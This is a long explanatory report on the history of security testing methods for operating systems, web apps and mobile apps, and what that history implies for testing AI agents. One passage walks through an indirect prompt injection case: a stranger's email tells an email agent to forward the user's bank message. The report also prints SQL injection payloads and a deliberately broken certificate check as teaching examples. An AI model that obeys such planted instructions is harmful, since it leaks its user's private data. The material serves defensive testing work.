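# How security testing matured for web, mobile and cloud systems, and what that predicts for AI agents

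## What is a security testing methodology, and how can its maturity be judged?

Security testing means examining a computer system for weaknesses that an attacker could use. A security testing methodology is a written procedure that specifies what testers examine, in what order, what counts as a finding and when they may stop. Engineers began writing these procedures for operating systems in the early 1970s, and later wrote them for web applications, mobile apps and cloud services. AI agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email or a browser, are the latest kind of system to need a testing methodology.

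In its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a "repeatable and documented" methodology because it makes tests consistent, lets new staff take over and saves money.

### Penetration tests, functional tests and scans

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system in order to find and demonstrate its weaknesses. In the definition from *CHECK penetration testing*, a page by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), testers use "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might".

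A functional test checks that a system's features work as specified, such as that the right password lets a user in and a wrong one does not. A penetration test looks for capabilities that nobody specified. Clark Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, a US Navy manual, described it as a test of "what is not there", since there are no specifications for flaws. One of his examples is TENEX, an operating system that compared a typed password with the stored one character by character, and stopped if the comparison reached a page of memory that the machine had not loaded. A user could place a guess across a page boundary to learn whether the first character was right, then the second, and so on. For a password of eight letters from an alphabet of 26, this reduced the maximum number of guesses from 26⁸, about 209 billion, to 8 × 26, or 208. A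 functional test of the login with one right password and one wrong one would have missed this flaw.

A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known kinds of weakness, with little or no human judgement. The scanner identifies the software on a machine and matches it against a database of known flaws. This is fast, but NIST warns that scans raise many false alarms and miss flaws that are not in the database. Scanners are also poor at recognising when several flaws that each look minor could together compromise the whole system. Most penetration tests look for such combinations. A scan is more like a doctor's check of blood pressure and cholesterol than a penetration test is, because the doctor also checks for conditions already on a list, although the NCSC uses this comparison for penetration tests.

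In the market, the distinction between a scan and a penetration test is unclear. Knowles, Baron and McGarr, in *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (2016), interviewed 54 people in the UK who sell, buy or oversee such tests. They described the amount of manual work needed to turn a scan into a penetration test as one of the most controversial questions in the trade.

### Why a test cannot show that no flaws remain

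Some of the people behind the first penetration tests already doubted what the tests could prove. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts how US defence agencies were moving in the late 1960s from computers in locked vaults to machines that many people shared from terminals. Some agencies wanted to keep classified data on machines that people without clearance also used. "Tiger teams" of experts tried to break into such systems to see whether they were safe. According to the history site Multicians, testers took control of a Defense Intelligence Agency system from a distant terminal in a test that ran from July 1971 to August 1972.

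Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an Air Force panel that no known tiger team had yet failed to break into a system. He still thought their value questionable, because the results depended on who was on the team and a failed attempt would leave the system's security unknown. Karger and Schell (1974) broke into Multics, one of the better protected systems of its day, and likewise concluded in *Multics Security Evaluation* that a tiger team can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that none do.

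A search for security flaws has no natural end, whereas a functional test is over when the testers reach the end of the specification. Weissman offered five stopping rules for a penetration test: a set number of flaws, a time limit, access to a dummy file, a sufficient breach of the security policy, or an empty budget, which he observed was the usual reason for stopping.

Anderson's "unknown" is probably a little too strong. Weissman held that a penetration test can put "a reasonable bound" on the knowledge and experience an intruder would need. If a skilled team fails after six months, that is some evidence that intruders with less skill or less time would also fail, but it is no evidence about better ones and applies only to the system the team tested.

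### The Flaw Hypothesis Methodology

It bothered Anderson that a test's results depend on the team, and a written method can reduce that dependence but not remove it. Weissman published his method, the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology, in 1973 at System Development Corporation, a US government contractor, and later called it the earliest and most widely used. In this method, testers guess at flaws, check the guesses, and use the correct ones to make better guesses.

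A university class project shows the method at a scale that is easy to follow. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* (Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues, 1980) describes how twelve students spent one semester applying it to the operating system behind some 25,000 user accounts at the University of Michigan. They had the full documentation and the system's code listings.

Testers begin by generating hypotheses: they study the system and write down every flaw they suspect. Weissman's list of good places to look includes past flaws in similar systems, unclear design, the interfaces between components, and actions that the manual forbids without explaining what happens if a user does them anyway. One Michigan hypothesis concerned subroutines, system code that a user's program could call. The program supplied a list of memory addresses where the subroutine should store its results.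 The subroutine checked that each address lay in the user's own memory, and then ran. But the list was also in the user's memory, so a user might be able to make the subroutine rewrite the list after checking it.

Next comes confirmation. Testers rank their suspicions by likelihood and damage, settle most of them by reading code and documents, and run live tests where reading is not enough. At Michigan a simple test program confirmed the flaw. To show that it mattered, the students picked a subroutine that reads a line from a file and returns, among other things, the line's number and its length. The attack then went as follows:

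1. The students set the address for the line number so that it pointed at another entry in the list, the one holding the address for the line length.
2. The subroutine checked the list. Every address lay in user memory, so it went ahead.
3. It wrote the line number over the entry for the length. The students had numbered the line so that this number was itself an address in protected memory.
4. It wrote the line length to that protected address. The students had chosen the length too.

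They could now write a value they chose into the area where the system stored each user's privileges. Changing one particular bit there let an intruder turn the protection off completely.

In the generalisation stage, testers ask whether a confirmed flaw belongs to a family. Hebbard and colleagues found the same flaw in several other subroutines and traced it to a gap between when the system checks a value and when it uses it. Weissman counted this pattern among the classic flaws as "time-of-check-to-time-of-use". Once testers know the family, they can look for its other members, which takes them back to the first stage.

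In the last stage, elimination, testers recommend repairs, or outside safeguards where a repair is impractical. All the known flaws were gone by the time the Michigan paper appeared. Weissman also wanted a retest, a repeat of a test after a fix to confirm that the weakness is gone. He wanted testers to repeat the whole penetration test, in case the repair had introduced new flaws.

Teachers of the method today often leave this stage out. Slides for UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) mark it "(maybe)", with a note that tests usually do not include it. The outline of UC Davis' *Lecture 23* (2026) ends with generalisation.

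Weissman expected four people using his method for six months on a weakly protected system to write about 1,000 hypotheses, assess about 400 of them and confirm 50 to 100 flaws. These are a practitioner's estimates for his own method, and they do not show how many flaws an equally skilled team would have found without it.

### Eight markers of maturity

The Flaw Hypothesis Methodology describes how a team can work, but not what usually goes wrong in a particular kind of system, such as an online shop. Testers also need that knowledge for each new technology, and it accumulates in steps that can be dated. This report uses eight of these steps as maturity markers.

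1. Someone describes the attack class in public. Until then every team has to discover it alone. Karger and Schell complained that the managers of penetrated systems kept the details secret, which did nothing to deter a sophisticated intruder and could delay a proper solution.
2. An awareness list ranks the common risks in a short document. The best known is the Top 10 of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Such a list adds shared names and an order of priority, but it does not explain how to test for anything.
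3. A testing guide adds the procedures, step by step, so that two testers can do the same work. It does not settle whether the system they tested is good enough.
4. A verification standard adds a pass mark, in the form of requirements that a system either meets or fails.
5. Dedicated tools make the checks cheap enough to repeat on a large number of systems. They need targets that resemble one another. Weissman recalled that early pattern-matching tools proved impractical because every processor, operating system and programming language needed its own version.
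6. Independent measurement of the tools shows how much they miss and how often they raise false alarms, for example by running them on software whose flaws the examiners already know. Without it, buyers have only the vendor's word.
7. A mandate is a law, contract or procurement rule that obliges someone to test, and so it reaches organisations that would not have bothered. The US Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to test their security at least once a year. Under the UK government's guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, teams that build public services must use both vulnerability assessments and penetration tests.
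8. Certification of testers or products gives customers a reason to trust work that they cannot judge for themselves. CHECK, the scheme under which NCSC-assured companies test UK public sector systems, certifies testers.

Testing methodologies do not always develop in this order. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1983 criteria for rating secure systems, required penetration tests for the higher ratings twelve years before the Navy manual explained in detail how to run one.

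A published document does not prove good practice either. The UK had more standards and certificates for penetration testing than most countries, but Knowles and colleagues still found that clients there received ambiguous and inconsistent services. They found problems mainly before the hands-on testing, when the parties agree on what to test, and after it, when the testers report what they found. They also found no empirical review of how effective penetration testing is in practice. The markers can therefore show when a field grew, but judging the quality of its testing requires separate evidence.

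### AI agents and the assumption behind classical testing

An ordinary program follows steps its programmer decided in advance, but in an AI agent, a language model picks an action after reading the user's request and any other text it has been given. Ordinary software around the model, called the tool layer, checks that action and carries it out. For example, an email agent might have one tool for reading messages and one for sending replies, and its user might ask it every morning to summarise the new mail and answer anything routine.

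Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads. Suppose a stranger emails the user about a late parcel and adds an instruction below the signature for any assistant handling the mailbox to include the latest message from the user's bank in its reply. The agent has to read the instruction to summarise the email, and it may act on it because the model receives both the instruction and the user's request as text. If the agent follows the instruction, the tool layer receives a request to reply to an email, which is part of the agent's normal work. The attacker has stolen no password and exploited no programming error. An adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes the attack to suit it, can also reword the instruction and send another email.

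Nondeterminism means giving different outputs or actions on repeated runs with the same input. Given the parcel email ten times, the agent might ignore the planted line nine times and obey it once. A single verdict of "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" describes this badly, so testers use an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal under stated conditions. Here it is 10 percent. The attempt budget, written *k*, is the number of tries the attacker or tester gets. With *k* = 1, a tester would most likely have seen nothing wrong.

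Classical testing assumes that a tester can reproduce a finding, that someone can fix it, and that a retest can show it is gone. Weissman's rules depend on this. The vendor supplies a "frozen" copy of the system, nobody alters it during the test, and the testers return after the repair. The Michigan flaw fits the assumption because a programmer could find and change the faulty code, and repeating the attack would show whether the change had worked. Some time-of-check flaws are harder to reproduce, because the opening is so brief that an attack needs careful timing and may fail on any given try, but a programmer can still find the gap in the code and close it. With the email agent, the attack fails in nine runs out of ten even without a fix, so a clean retest may not mean the flaw is gone. The agent's choice to obey the stranger also came from inside the model, where there may be no faulty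 line of code to correct.

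## How did web application testing become a standard and required practice?

Web applications are programs people use through a browser, such as online shops and webmail. By the late 1990s, many used databases of customers and orders, and anyone with a browser could send them input. Security professionals probably understand SQL injection better than any other flaw in these programs, and its history shows how web testing developed.

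### SQL injection

SQL is the language in which an application sends requests, called queries, to a database. Suppose a login page builds its query by pasting the visitor's name and password into a template. If Anna types the password "tulip", the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'anna' AND password = 'tulip'
```

The database looks for a row in which both values match, and the application lets Anna in if one comes back. (A real site should store passwords only in scrambled form, but the weakness is the same.) The quotation marks tell the database where each value begins and ends. Now an attacker leaves the password empty and types `anna' --` as the name:

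```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'anna' --' AND password = ''
```

The attacker's quotation mark ends the name early. The two hyphens start a comment, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check. It returns Anna's row, and the application logs the attacker in as Anna. The attack works because the database receives a single string, with nothing to mark which characters came from the programmer and which from the visitor.

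*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), published in issue 54 of the hacker magazine Phrack on 25 December 1998, gave the first public description of SQL injection. The author's name is a pseudonym of Jeff Forristal, according to *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (eSecurity Planet, 2013). Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 would run two queries placed one after the other, so a visitor to an online phone directory could enter a phone number followed by a second query. This version of the attack needs no quotation mark, so a filter that neutralises quotation marks would not stop it. A colleague of the author had told Microsoft, which replied that this was not a problem. In February 2000 the same author published *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000), an account of a real attack on a security website's discussion forum.

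The 1998 article also contained the cure, which was to pass the visitor's input to the database as parameters. In a parameterised query, the programmer writes placeholders where the values will go:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

The application sends this text and the two values separately. The database works out the structure of the query without the values, so it treats `anna' --` as a name, which matches nobody. David C writes in the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the database engine can then never interpret the input as an instruction, a guarantee that language models do not offer. A placeholder can stand only for a value, so when the visitor supplies the name of a table, as in a Microsoft sample script among the 1998 examples, a developer has to check the input against a list of permitted names.

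### OWASP's list, guide and standard

Developers had been able to read about the fix since 1998, but testers had no agreed way to check whether an application used it. On 24 September 2001, Mark Curphey announced the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) on a security mailing list. In his message, which OWASP keeps on its history page, he explained that someone on the list had suggested a project to define an "industry standard testing methodology" for web applications. The plan had since grown to include design, development and deployment. The volunteers planned to agree on categories of attack first and then develop the methodology.

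The testing methodology took more than three years to develop, and it came after OWASP's awareness list, the Top 10, which was first published in 2003 and was originally a list of vulnerabilities that needed immediate repair. OWASP's *Testing Guide Frontispiece* (2014) dates version 1.1 of a penetration checklist to July 2004 and version 1.0 of the Testing Guide to December 2004. That first version of the Testing Guide was probably more of a start than a finished method. *Announcing the OWASP Guide To Securing Web Applications and Services 2.0* (van der Stock, 2005), presented at the Black Hat conference the following summer, introduced a new edition of OWASP's guide for developers, with about 350 controls compared with about 50 in the first edition. The slides still listed the Testing Project as "in the pipeline".

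OWASP's own pages give different dates for the next two editions. The frontispiece gives 25 December 2006 for version 2 and 15 September 2008 for version 3, while the project page gives 10 February 2007 and 16 December 2008. The later dates are safer, at least for version 3, because according to the project page, volunteers completed a draft of that edition only in November 2008. Version 4 came out on 17 September 2014 and raised the number of test cases from 64 to 87.

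One of OWASP's test pages, OWASP's *SQL Server Testing AoC*, shows what a test case asks of a tester. The tester opens a login page and types `' or '1'='1` into it. If the string goes into both fields, a vulnerable application sends this:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' or '1'='1' AND password = '' or '1'='1'
```

Since '1' always equals '1', every row matches, and the application will often log the tester in as the first user in the table. In another step, the tester makes the database try to convert its version text into a whole number. The conversion fails, and if the site shows database errors to visitors, the error message contains that text. The tester then knows which version is running and can look up its published flaws. Two testers who follow these steps on the same application should get the same result.

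Other test cases require more judgement. A draft of the guide's fourth edition (OWASP, 2013) includes tests of "business logic", such as whether a user can use a function more often than the owner intended. The tester therefore has to know the owner's intent. In his foreword, Eoin Keary, who had led the project from 2005 to 2007, advised readers not to use the guide as a checklist, because new vulnerabilities keep appearing, so no list can be complete.

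The guide is now called the Web Security Testing Guide. As of April 2026 the latest release was version 4.2, and OWASP was developing version 5.0. Each test has an identifier, such as WSTG-INFO-02 for the second test in the information-gathering category. Since the numbers can change between editions, OWASP recommends including the version, as in WSTG-v41-INFO-02. A client who sees a versioned identifier in a report can look up the exact procedure the tester followed.

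OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) sets a pass mark, which the guide and the Top 10 do not. It was first released in 2009 and most recently revised as version 5.0 in May 2025. It requires, for example, that database queries use parameters or an equivalent protection. A reviewer with access to the code can confirm that each query uses parameters, though they still have to find all the queries. If a tester instead types quotation marks into a form and the attack fails, a better attack might still have worked.

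The eighth and latest Top 10 came out in 2025. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a review by a penetration tester at a security firm, shows how far the list has moved from concrete flaws. Half of the list's categories now cover more than 30 kinds of weakness each. Injection, which held first place for most of the list's history, fell to third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. "Broken access control", where users can reach data or functions that should be closed to them, came first both times. OWASP now calls the Top 10 primarily an awareness document and recommends the ASVS to anyone who needs a testable standard. NVISO bases its own assessments on the ASVS and considers it unwise to order a penetration test "according to the Top 10", as clients evidently still do.

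### Proxies and scanners

Web testers do much of their manual work through an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the tester's browser and the site. It shows each request before it leaves the browser's side and lets the tester change it. If a page offers a menu with quantities from 1 to 10, the tester can pick 1 and change it to −1 in the request to see whether the server checks the number or relies on the menu to limit it. OWASP had its own proxy, WebScarab, by 2005.

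Web scanners are designed to carry out a whole security test without a human tester. A crawler follows links to find pages and input fields. An attack module then sends suspicious values to each field, and an analysis module checks the responses for signs of a flaw, such as a database error. In 2010 vendors charged up to $32,500 for such a scanner, while a licence for Burp, a proxy with a built-in scanner, cost £125.

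Two studies from 2010 measured what the scanners could find. In *State of the art automated black-box web application vulnerability testing*, Bau, Bursztein and colleagues ran eight leading scanners on a purpose-built application and on old versions of popular web software with known flaws. Many of the scanners missed "stored" flaws, in which the application saves an attacker's input and the input does harm when another page later uses it.

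The other study named the products. Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010), in *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, built a photo-sharing site called WackoPicko, planted 16 vulnerabilities in it and ran eleven scanners against it, eight proprietary and three open-source. Each scanner ran in three ways: with only the address of the home page, with a valid login, and after a person had used it as a proxy while visiting every vulnerable page. No scanner found more than six of the 16 flaws, even with that much help, and no scanner found any of these eight:

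- a stored SQL injection, in which the site put the first name from a user's registration into a later query
- a stored script on the photo comment page, which worked only after the user had confirmed a preview
- a photo upload that could overwrite files elsewhere on the server
- an administrator account with the name "admin" and the password "admin"
- administrator session numbers that went up by one each time, so that an attacker could guess them
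- a user number in a web address that anyone could change to see other people's profiles
- paid, high-quality photos that were open to anyone who had the address
- a coupon that a customer could apply repeatedly until the price reached zero

A group of students with average security skills found everything except the open photo addresses.

The scanners did best on flaws that respond immediately to a standard string. All eleven found the plain SQL injection in the login form, although only six did so when given just the home page address. They did badly on flaws that took several steps to reach. Only two ever uploaded a picture, and only after a person had demonstrated the steps. Some scanners also missed their own successful attacks. NTOSpider logged in as "admin" without reporting the weak password, and Webinspect planted a working malicious script in a photo comment without reporting it.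 The scanners could not find flaws like the coupon one because they have no information about what the shop's owner wants to allow.

The number of false alarms varied widely among the scanners. Webinspect, which cost between $6,000 and $30,000, raised 215 in its simplest run, mostly because it misread the site in two basic ways. Milescan raised none but detected very little. Hailstorm did not attack the site's guestbook at all in its simplest run, possibly because of a default "turbo" mode that its vendor said caught 95% of vulnerabilities.

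These results come from one invented site and from product versions that are now more than 15 years old. *Why Johnny Still Can't Pentest* (Khalil, 2018) returned to the question with open-source scanners, and its title suggests that they also fell short. The order of difficulty in the 2010 results has probably held up better than the scores, because it follows from how scanners work.

### How the card industry made testing compulsory

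Doupé and colleagues noted that several standards had begun to require web scanners, most notably the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Card companies impose this standard by contract on businesses that store, process or transmit card data. A small online shop could therefore be required to test even if it had never heard of OWASP.

Version 1.0, Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004), carries the date 15 December 2004, the same month as the first OWASP Testing Guide. Three of its clauses matter here:

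- Clause 6.5 told businesses to develop web applications according to secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's, and to review their own code for vulnerabilities. It referred them to the Top 10 and listed ten kinds of flaw, including SQL injection.
- Clause 11.2 required vulnerability scans of the network at least every quarter and after significant changes. A scanning company approved by the card industry had to carry out the external scans.
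- Clause 11.3 required a penetration test of both the network and the applications at least once a year, and again after significant changes.

Clause 11.3 was a single sentence and specified no method. The only OWASP document that the standard named was the Top 10. When the card industry revised the standard in September 2006, Jeremiah Grossman, the founder of a web security company, pointed out that the new version still recommended the Top 10 to software developers, even though the list's creators had objected that it was not made for that purpose. Grossman (2006) also asked how strongly anyone would enforce the rules, and whether they would use fines, higher fees or suspensions.

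More than three years after clause 11.3 appeared, the PCI Security Standards Council, which the five big card brands had founded to run the standard, explained what it meant by a penetration test. Its *Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing* (2008) stated that the quarterly scans did not count as one. A company's own staff could do the test if they were experienced and did not report to the managers of the systems under test. If the testers broke in, the company should correct the flaw and repeat the test until it came out clean. Weissman had asked for this retest, but the council's document was guidance, and the council did not require a report of the results.

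The obligation to have a penetration testing methodology came later still. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard, v3.2* (2016) dates version 3.0 to November 2013. That version included a provision for businesses to adopt a methodology based on accepted approaches, such as NIST's 2008 guide. This became compulsory in mid-2015, a few months after the Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) appeared. In version 4.0 this is clause 11.4, and businesses must define, document and implement their methodology, according to GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing*.

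The 2006 revision had also added clause 6.6, which was specific to web applications. Businesses could either have a specialist organisation review all their custom code for common vulnerabilities or install an application firewall, which inspects incoming requests and blocks those that look like attacks. The clause was only a recommendation until 30 June 2008. Grossman thought carrying it out would take "an army of thousands". SC Media's *Shedding some light on PCI DSS* criticised the confusion the clause created, and in October 2008 the PCI Security Standards Council issued a supplement to explain it, *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified*.

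A code review can lead to a flaw being fixed, whereas a firewall leaves the flaw in place and tries to block attacks on it. The firewall approach eventually became mandatory. The unofficial copy of version 4.0.1 in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.4.1* still lists a manual or automated review at least every 12 months as a way to comply. But a newer clause, 6.4.2, binding since 31 March 2025, requires an automated system that continually detects and blocks attacks. This removes the option of relying on reviews, according to Kroll's *The Impact of PCI DSS 4.0 on Organizational Penetration Testing Strategies*. The yearly penetration test remains a separate requirement.

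### TJX and Heartland

Two very large thefts of card data tested the mandate in its first years. In January 2007 TJX, a US group of discount stores, disclosed a break-in, and it later said that at least 45.7 million card numbers had been stolen. The intruders had got in through store wireless networks that used WEP, an old and weak form of encryption. Two years later Heartland, which processes card payments for shops, disclosed a break-in that had begun with SQL injection. US prosecutors put the number of card numbers stolen at about 130 million.

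The testing rules were older than these losses. The 2004 standard already required yearly penetration tests, named SQL injection and barred businesses from relying on WEP alone. The 2006 revision, which included a clause on web applications, also came before TJX's announcement.

The TJX breach did lead to tighter rules elsewhere. In May 2007 Minnesota passed a law that barred merchants from keeping the most sensitive card data after a payment had gone through and made violators liable for banks' costs after a breach. The card standard had prohibited keeping such data since 2004. The October 2008 edition of PCI DSS set dates for phasing out WEP. The minimum frequency of penetration tests stayed at one a year.

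Heartland's breach is harder to reconcile with the case for mandatory testing, because the company passed its PCI assessment in 2008 while the intruders were already at work. (A later section discusses how far to trust a certified assessor's verdict.) The scope of the tests may explain this. The intruders came in through a web page on Heartland's corporate network and took months to reach the payment systems. Under the council's 2008 guidance, a business that had isolated its card data from its other systems could limit the penetration test to the isolated part. A tester who kept to that limit could miss a flaw in a corporate web page, even though an intruder who exploited it might later find a way into the isolated part. It is not clear whether this happened at Heartland, but limiting required tests to the systems the rule-maker cares about gives attackers an obvious reason to start elsewhere.

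### Did SQL injection decline, and why?

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote in December 2025 that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and that a decade of compromises and data leaks then led to better defaults. He says SQL injection is now "rarely seen in websites". A peak around 2010 is plausible, because in the late 2000s the Pwnie Awards, annual prizes given by security researchers, noted a surge of automated SQL injection that had reportedly compromised more than half a million websites.

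MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the public CVE catalogue of software flaws, ranks kinds of weakness by how often they appear there and how severe they are. SQL injection came third in its 2024 ranking and second in 2025. This does not quite contradict the second half of David C's claim, because the catalogue mostly covers software that many people install, such as shop systems and website plug-ins. A flaw in a site that a company built for itself rarely gets an entry. The count also goes up when more people look for flaws. But the ranking does mean that developers still write large numbers of injectable queries.

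The MOVEit case shows how much damage one SQL injection flaw can do. Companies and governments use MOVEit Transfer to send each other large files, often with sensitive contents. In May 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p used a previously unknown SQL injection flaw in it to steal data from more than two thousand organisations. Such flaws are probably rare in the typical website today, but their rarity is a poor guide to the risk. All those victims were exposed through a single product, which would hardly have affected the results of a survey of websites.

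If the typical site did improve, testers may have found the flaws and had them repaired, or developers may have moved to tools that do not produce them. Most new sites rely on a framework, a ready-made base of code that handles common jobs such as querying the database. Popular frameworks use parameterised queries unless the developer deliberately avoids them. NVISO's reviewer writes that a SQL injection now "almost requires additional effort from the developers to introduce". In 2013 PHP, the language behind a large share of websites, deprecated its old MySQL functions, which did not support parameterised queries, and it removed them in 2015.

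The timing suggests that safer defaults did more to reduce attacks than testing guides and mandates did. If David C's date is right, attacks kept growing for about six years after the first testing guide and the first mandate, and fell only in the years when safer frameworks and libraries became normal. Developers had been able to read about the fix since 1998, so ignorance among experts did not cause the delay. A more important factor was that the easy way to write a query was still unsafe.

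A comparison with access control offers weak evidence that frameworks, rather than testing, reduced SQL injection. Testers looked for both kinds of flaw under the same guides and mandate. Frameworks can parameterise a query for the developer, but developers still have to specify which customers should see which invoices. Injection fell down the OWASP Top 10 even after OWASP merged another large category, malicious scripts in web pages, into it in 2021, while access control rose to first place and stayed there. However, SQL injection was also easier to test for. In 2010, scanners could find the simple cases but could not find access control flaws at all, so better testing could have produced the same pattern. The Top 10 is also a ranking, so a category can fall just because others grew.

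No study seems to have separated the effect of testing from that of safer defaults, and the two were never fully independent. Penetration testers kept finding SQL injection and recommending parameterised queries, which must have added to the pressure on framework and language maintainers. Still, a test can lead to fixes only in the application tested, and only if someone acts on the report. A safer default protects every application that developers later build with it, including those nobody tests. It does not protect old code, where testers are still likely to find SQL injection.

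## What did mobile apps add to the methods inherited from the web?

Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, and Google followed in October with the Android Market, now Google Play. Many apps exchange data with a server, and testers can attack that server much as they would a website's, by placing an intercepting proxy between it and the phone. The part of the app that runs on the phone needed new methods, because the developer does not control the device.

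### The part of the app on the phone

A web application's most sensitive code and data normally stay on the owner's server, but a mobile developer gives every user a copy of the program. An attacker can install it, turn it back into readable code, search it for keys or passwords, and alter it. Suppose an app stores "premium = no" in a settings file and unlocks its paid features if the value is "yes". Android normally stops other apps from changing that file, but OWASP's *MASTG-TEST-0338* points out that an attacker can still change such data through a backup or on a rooted phone, where someone has removed the system's restrictions. A tester who only watched the network traffic could easily miss this weakness.

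Mobile apps also store data on the phone, where a thief or another app may be able to read it. OWASP put insecure storage first in its Mobile Top 10 of 2012, and listed passwords and transaction histories among the data that apps left in places such as databases, log files and memory cards. Google's Android Developers page *Sensitive Data Stored in External Storage* warns that any app on the device can read files in the older kind of shared storage.

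The operating system also controls access through permissions, which an app needs before it can use the phone's location or camera. A permission controls whether an app can read the data, but not what it does with the data afterwards. For example, a weather app has a good reason to ask for the user's location, but could then also send it to an advertiser.

A company usually orders a web penetration test to protect its own system from outsiders. Mobile apps also gave users and employers a reason to test other people's programs, usually without the source code.

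### Where apps sent private data

Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010), in *TaintDroid*, modified Android so that it could follow private data through an app while the app was running. Their system works as follows:

1. When an app asks for something private, such as the phone's location, the system attaches a label (a "taint") to the data.
2. The label follows the data into other variables, files and messages to other apps. If the app joins the coordinates to a piece of text, the new text carries the label too.
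3. When labelled data leaves the phone over the network, the system records the label, the app and the destination.

Of 1,100 popular free apps, 358 requested internet access together with access to the location, camera or microphone. The researchers picked 30 of these 358 at random and tried out each one by hand in May 2010, for a little over 100 minutes in total. TaintDroid flagged 105 connections. The researchers judged 37 to be clearly legitimate, such as requests for a map of the user's surroundings, and the other 68, from 20 apps, to be potential misuse.

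Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers, in some cases without showing an advertisement. Seven sent the phone's unique device number to their own servers without mentioning this in any licence terms. Two sent the phone number and the SIM card's serial number, and one did so right after installation, before the user had opened it.

The sample contained only apps that had asked for both sensitive data and a way to send it out, so two thirds is not an estimate for all apps. Still, the later journal version of *TaintDroid* reports a similar share in a 2012 test, so the problem did not go away quickly.

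These apps were probably working as their developers intended, so a search for programming errors would have found nothing. The researchers had to ask whether the user had agreed to the transfer. TaintDroid can also miss leaks. For example, an app could check whether the first digit of a phone number is 7 and, if so, write a new 7, which has no label because the app didn't copy it from the number. TaintDroid also could not flag leaks in features that the testers did not open.

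### Broken encryption in Android apps

When someone checks a bank balance over public Wi-Fi, whoever runs the network can try to pose as the bank. TLS, the successor to SSL and the encryption behind https addresses, prevents this with certificates. The bank's server presents a certificate signed by an authority the phone trusts, and the phone checks the signature, the expiry date and the site's name. Browser makers write this check once for every website, and the browser warns the user if it fails. An app developer can replace the check or switch it off, for instance to get a test server working. If the check is still off when the app reaches the store, an attacker can use a false certificate to read or change the data the app sends and receives, without the user seeing a warning.

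In *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android* (2012), Sascha Fahl and colleagues measured how common this was. They built a tool called MalloDroid, which examined 13,500 apps from Google Play and flagged just over 1,000. Softpedia (2012) gives this as 17% of the apps that contained https addresses. The team also examined 100 selected apps by hand and confirmed that 41 were open to attack. According to The Hacker News (2012), they captured logins for accounts including PayPal, Facebook and banks.

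The 41 vulnerable apps are a firmer result than the 1,000 flagged ones. In Threatpost's *Research Shows Serious Problems With Android App SSL Implementations*, the security researcher Jon Oberheide cautioned that an app may contain the faulty code without ever running it, for example because the developer uses it only for debugging. Some of the 1,000 flagged apps were therefore probably safe in use. But the team chose the 100 apps, so the result doesn't show that 41% of the store was vulnerable.

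### A standard and a testing guide

For mobile apps, OWASP again began with an awareness list, the Mobile Top 10. *What is OWASP MASVS?*, by the security vendor Approov, dates the first edition to 2010, although the early edition on OWASP's wiki is dated 2012. The OWASP site now has a 2024 edition.

OWASP released version 1.0 of its Mobile Application Security Verification Standard (MASVS) in January 2018, almost ten years after the app stores opened. For the web, OWASP had published its testing guide about five years before its verification standard, but it developed the mobile standard and testing guide together. Research tools such as TaintDroid and MalloDroid came out years before either mobile document.

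The first MASVS had a baseline level, L1, a stricter level, L2, for apps that handle sensitive data, and a set of requirements, R, for apps that need to resist tampering and reverse engineering. In August 2022 the project renamed itself OWASP Mobile App Security, partly because it had shared a name with its testing guide (NowSecure interview, 2023). Version 2.0.0, dated 1 April 2023 in CISO2CISO's copy of the *Mobile Application Security Verification Standard*, reduced the standard to shorter, more abstract requirements and moved the levels to the testing guide. A test report that certifies an app to "MASVS L1" therefore refers to the old standard, as the vendor Appknox points out. Version 2.1.0 added a privacy category in January 2024, more than 13 years after TaintDroid.

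The testing guide, now called the MASTG, took three more years to catch up with the new standard. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of mastg* shows that the first two revisions after the standard mostly moved the old tests to separate pages. Version 2.0 came out in June 2026 with more than 860 tests, demonstrations, techniques and other entries. In August OWASP released the first stable version of the MASWE, a list of 78 weaknesses that links the standard's requirements to the tests. The list had been in beta since 2024, and according to NowSecure, 89 of its 119 draft entries were still placeholders.

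### From a requirement to a test

The flaw that Fahl and colleagues measured shows how these documents fit together:

- **Requirement.** MASVS-NETWORK-1 reads: "The app secures all network traffic according to the current best practices." A tester could not pass or fail an app on this sentence alone.
- **Weakness.** One way to break the requirement is to accept certificates without checking them properly. OWASP's *MASWE-0052*, from the beta list, describes this weakness and links it to nine tests, two of which concern iPhone apps.
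- **Test.** One of the nine, MASTG-TEST-0282, tells the tester to turn the app back into readable code and find every use of `checkServerTrusted`, a function that Android apps can use to check a server's certificate. The app fails if its own version of the function does not check the certificate properly.
- **Demonstration.** OWASP's *MASTG-DEMO-0054* supplies a small app with the flaw, so that testers can compare their results with the expected output.

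The demonstration app connects to a website whose certificate has expired. Its version of the function is empty:

```
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) {
}
```

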